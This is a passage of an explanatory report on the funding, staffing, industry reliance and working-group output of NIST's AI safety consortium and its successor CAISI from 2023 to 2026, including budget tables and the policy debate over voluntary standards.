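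The lawmakers also worried about the quality of the research. They wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to give evidence for their claims. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as work that had not been through academic peer review. They asked for a staff briefing on how the institute would award its grants, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence, which later joined the consortium, thought the letter showed that Congress was beginning to see "how much measurement matters" when it decides how to regulate AI.

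A NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson said NIST would carry out its duties under Biden's order openly and transparently, but wouldn't say whether staff had named RAND at the November briefing. Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the lawmakers' letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED report reposted by AIPressRoom. On December 19, five days after the letter, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for evaluating and red-teaming AI models. WIRED could not establish whether this was a reaction to the lawmakers.

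## NIST's funding and buildings, and what voluntary work produced

In January 2024, a month after the House letter, a bipartisan group of senators asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to help set up the AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat reported the request and put NIST's total budget at just over $1.6 billion. The consortium had far less than $10 million.

### Three separate sums

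NIST's total budget pays for research on subjects ranging from microelectronics to building safety. It also includes money that Congress sends through NIST to outside projects. In 2023, for example, NIST's construction account held $462 million, but about 70% was for projects elsewhere, mainly at universities, as Thomas reported in *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* (2023).

The $10 million was for the institute alone. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for its successor, CAISI, for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

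The consortium doesn't seem to have a budget line of its own. When it started, members paid $1,000 a year, so 280 members would bring in at most $280,000. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the full cost of one technical employee at CAISI to be about $350,000 a year, more than all the fees together. The fees are also too small to give any member leverage, since NIST would lose only $1,000 a year if Google left.

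### Reliance on members

Members' other contributions, such as staff time, models and computing power, matter much more.

To test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, NIST needs access to the model, enough computing power for thousands of attempts, and security experts to judge the results. A large developer can supply all of this. But if the developer's engineers also decide what counts as a success, the test may favor their product, and NIST needs its own experts to notice the bias.

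Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that Biden's order had created "an unfunded mandate". Chowdhury understood why the White House had used an order, since any bill would have struggled to pass. Chowdhury was talking about the institute, but the consortium's tasks came from the same order.

Companies filled part of the gap. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources and Microsoft was offering engineering teams, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service. Amazon's contribution was half of what the senators had requested. Some people in the AI field feared that such help would give large companies outsized influence, though the contributions alone are not evidence that a company influenced a test. The summary describes both contributions as support for the institute,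 but it also describes the consortium's 200-odd members as the institute's backers, so the help may have come through the consortium.

More public money would reduce this reliance but not end it, because only developers can provide their unreleased models. NIST's close ties with companies are much older than the funding gap. Laurie Locascio, NIST's outgoing director, said in December 2024 that the agency had worked with companies for decades and had "a pretty seamless relationship with them" (Basu, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024).

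One proposed remedy is the EPIC Act, a bill in Congress that would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships more flexibly than the government can, but it could also increase the reliance on industry, because some donors might be companies whose models CAISI tests.

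### Leaking laboratories

NIST's buildings have been deteriorating for years. Its main campus, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, has 62 buildings and other structures, 26 of which date from 1962 to 1966, according to the National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023), which NIST commissioned at the direction of Congress.

The study's committee found that power outages had destroyed a $6 million electron microscope and that water leaks had destroyed another worth $2.5 million. Such problems reduced researchers' productivity by 10% to 40%, depending on the laboratory. The committee endorsed a plan for spending $300 million to $400 million a year on construction for 12 years, plus $120 million to $150 million a year on maintenance. In 2023 Congress gave NIST $130 million for maintenance and nothing for construction on its own campuses, according to Thomas.

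The Post's article linked these problems to AI. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of the article, more than a dozen people, including current and former employees and Biden administration officials, described black mold, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet, leaks, floods and too few staff. The two former NIST officials named in the summary both left in 2018, so their memories of covering a microscope with a tarp and catching drips in a bucket were about six years old. The National Academies study is better evidence of the buildings' condition in the 2020s.

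The White House replied that NIST's AI work "is not being carried out in any of the facilities" mentioned in the article. A Commerce Department spokesman said NIST was carrying out its duties under the order effectively but would need more resources in the long term.

The White House's reply is plausible. An electron microscope needs steady power and a controlled climate, but a researcher can test a language model from any office with a good connection to a data center. Consortium members can also work on their own premises. Blackouts and bad internet would interrupt AI work only if they affected the offices where NIST does it.

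NIST's decaying facilities probably do more damage indirectly than directly. According to the American Institute of Physics, a panel reviewing NIST's physics laboratories found that the state of the facilities makes it harder to hire, especially the most sought-after candidates. AI specialists can already earn more in industry. Repairs also compete with AI work for money.

### NIST's money since 2024

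NIST's total budget fell to $1.46 billion in fiscal 2024. That May, Locascio told the House Science Committee that the agency had frozen hiring, reduced its number of students and postdocs and scaled back some programs, as Taylor reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). Frank Lucas, the committee's chair, praised NIST's AI work but worried that its new duties would distract it from its core programs.

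In February 2025, all of NIST's probationary employees, who are usually in their first year, expected to lose their jobs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The AI Safety Institute was barely a year old, so this would have removed much of its staff. Fortune (2025) cited reports that the administration would fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". But the institute survived under its new name and was still assessing models in 2026.

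The table shows NIST's budget in millions of dollars, using figures that Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, presented that March.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 |
| Maintenance and repairs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Outside projects chosen by Congress | 303.0 | 0.0 | 663.2 |
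| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 |

NIST's total budget rose by 60% in 2026, but 96% of the increase went to outside projects. Funding for its own research fell by $13.3 million. President Trump had proposed a much larger cut, which would have reduced research funding to $707.2 million. NIST planned to protect its work on critical and emerging technologies, including AI, and spread the cut across other areas. Its maintenance funding is now within the range the National Academies committee endorsed, but NIST still gets nothing for new construction or major renovation.

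### CAISI's budget and staff

CAISI has about $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. At $350,000 per employee, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought nothing else. The institute estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version of that work.

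The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, Roll Call reported.

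CAISI also lacks stable leadership. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The head of NIST has since been acting director as well. CAISI also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that politics or deference to industry could affect CAISI's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

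The turmoil could slow the consortium's work too, although the consortium also draws on scientists from other parts of NIST.

### What members have to do

Even with more funding, NIST couldn't make members do much. The 2023 cooperative agreement requires only reasonable efforts from them, so a developer that had promised engineers for a project could move them to a product launch and argue that it had still complied. Members can also leave on 30 days' notice, which a developer could do if it disliked the test that the group was writing.

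The agreement also leaves tests of specific models that raise national security concerns to separate agreements. This is sensible, since few people would want NIST to share a model's results on biological weapons with 280 organizations. But it means CAISI, not the consortium, is responsible for finding out whether a new model is dangerous.

The ABC News story compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The consortium can help design a similar test for AI, but no developer has to run it or publish the results.

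### What the working groups produced

The table compares the tasks NIST set at the start with the work members presented at the December 2024 plenary. NIST did not say which group each presentation came from, so the matching is approximate.

| Working group | Task | Presented in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Guidance on developing generative AI safely | Findings on a voluntary template for reporting how organizations manage its risks |
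| Synthetic content | Guidance and tools for authenticating digital content | Nothing listed |
| Capability evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities | Ways to improve tests for chemical and biological misuse |
| Red-teaming | Guidance, methods and skills for red-teaming | Nothing listed |
| Safety and security | Guidance on assessing and managing models' safety and security | An assessment of the difficulties in preventing deliberate misuse |

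NIST listed only "several key developments", so the other two groups may have done work it left out. Ten months after the launch, all the listed work was still at an early stage, consisting of research findings and suggestions for next steps. That is reasonable progress for a new research group but well short of finished benchmarks.

The reporting template was the output closest to something an organization could use. It accompanies NIST's Generative AI Profile, which Biden's order had requested as a companion to the risk management framework. NIST didn't credit the consortium with writing the profile itself.

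Later documents add little about what the consortium produced. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (January 2025) listed NIST's voluntary guidelines and the formation of the consortium as separate recent achievements. When NIST announced the renamed consortium in May 2026, it didn't name any guideline, benchmark or test that the members had completed. Members may well have improved NIST's guidance by commenting on drafts, but the agency hasn't made it easy to identify those improvements.

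The change of government weeks after the plenary explains some of this, because the consortium seems to have been largely inactive from then until its relaunch.

### The six task groups of 2026

The new groups have more specific assignments, according to NIST:

- AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft will write early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its intended use.
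- AI Documentation Cards will produce templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- Annotation for AI Risks & Validity will help build a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods will identify the main gaps in the science of evaluation and decide which matter most.
- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations will work with IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services, on making language models more dependable.
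- Chemical and Biological Security will share insights on measuring and evaluating AI in those fields.

The first three groups are supposed to deliver a draft standard, a set of templates and a tool kit, so outsiders will be able to tell whether they succeeded. The chemical and biological group may do valuable work, but its task is to share insights, and almost any discussion would meet that goal.

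By early December, four months after the planned restart, NIST didn't appear to have published anything from the six groups, though it was too soon to judge them. NIST did launch the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). But it announced the platform in July, before the groups were due to start, and there's no sign that the consortium built it.

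### Are methods useful without legal force?

Supporters reply that people use good measurements without being forced to. According to Basu, NIST has never been a regulator, yet it created a DNA profiling standard and has studied bias in facial recognition for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that NIST's voluntary guidelines already shape AI frameworks at the world's largest companies. More than 90 groups, including OpenAI, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, supported the agency's funding request for fiscal 2025.

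There's a good economic argument for this view. A bank choosing between two models can't compare them if each developer uses its own test. Every buyer would benefit from a common test, but no single company has much reason to pay for one or would be trusted to write it alone. A public body can bring the companies together to develop one.

Voluntary standards are also easier to update as the technology changes, while enforceable rules are better at making companies comply, as Tech Policy Press noted. The two can work together, because a legislature that wants to require testing needs a test to refer to.

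The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a developer about to release a model may prefer not to find out about them, or not to tell anyone, whereas the bank wants to know when a model fails. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

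Congress has so far mostly considered giving NIST more voluntary work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved bills for a voluntary program to track flaws in AI systems and a pilot program for documenting models. The pilot resembles the work of the consortium's documentation group. Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were also before Congress on December 4, 2026, according to the news outlet Transformer, but none had become law.
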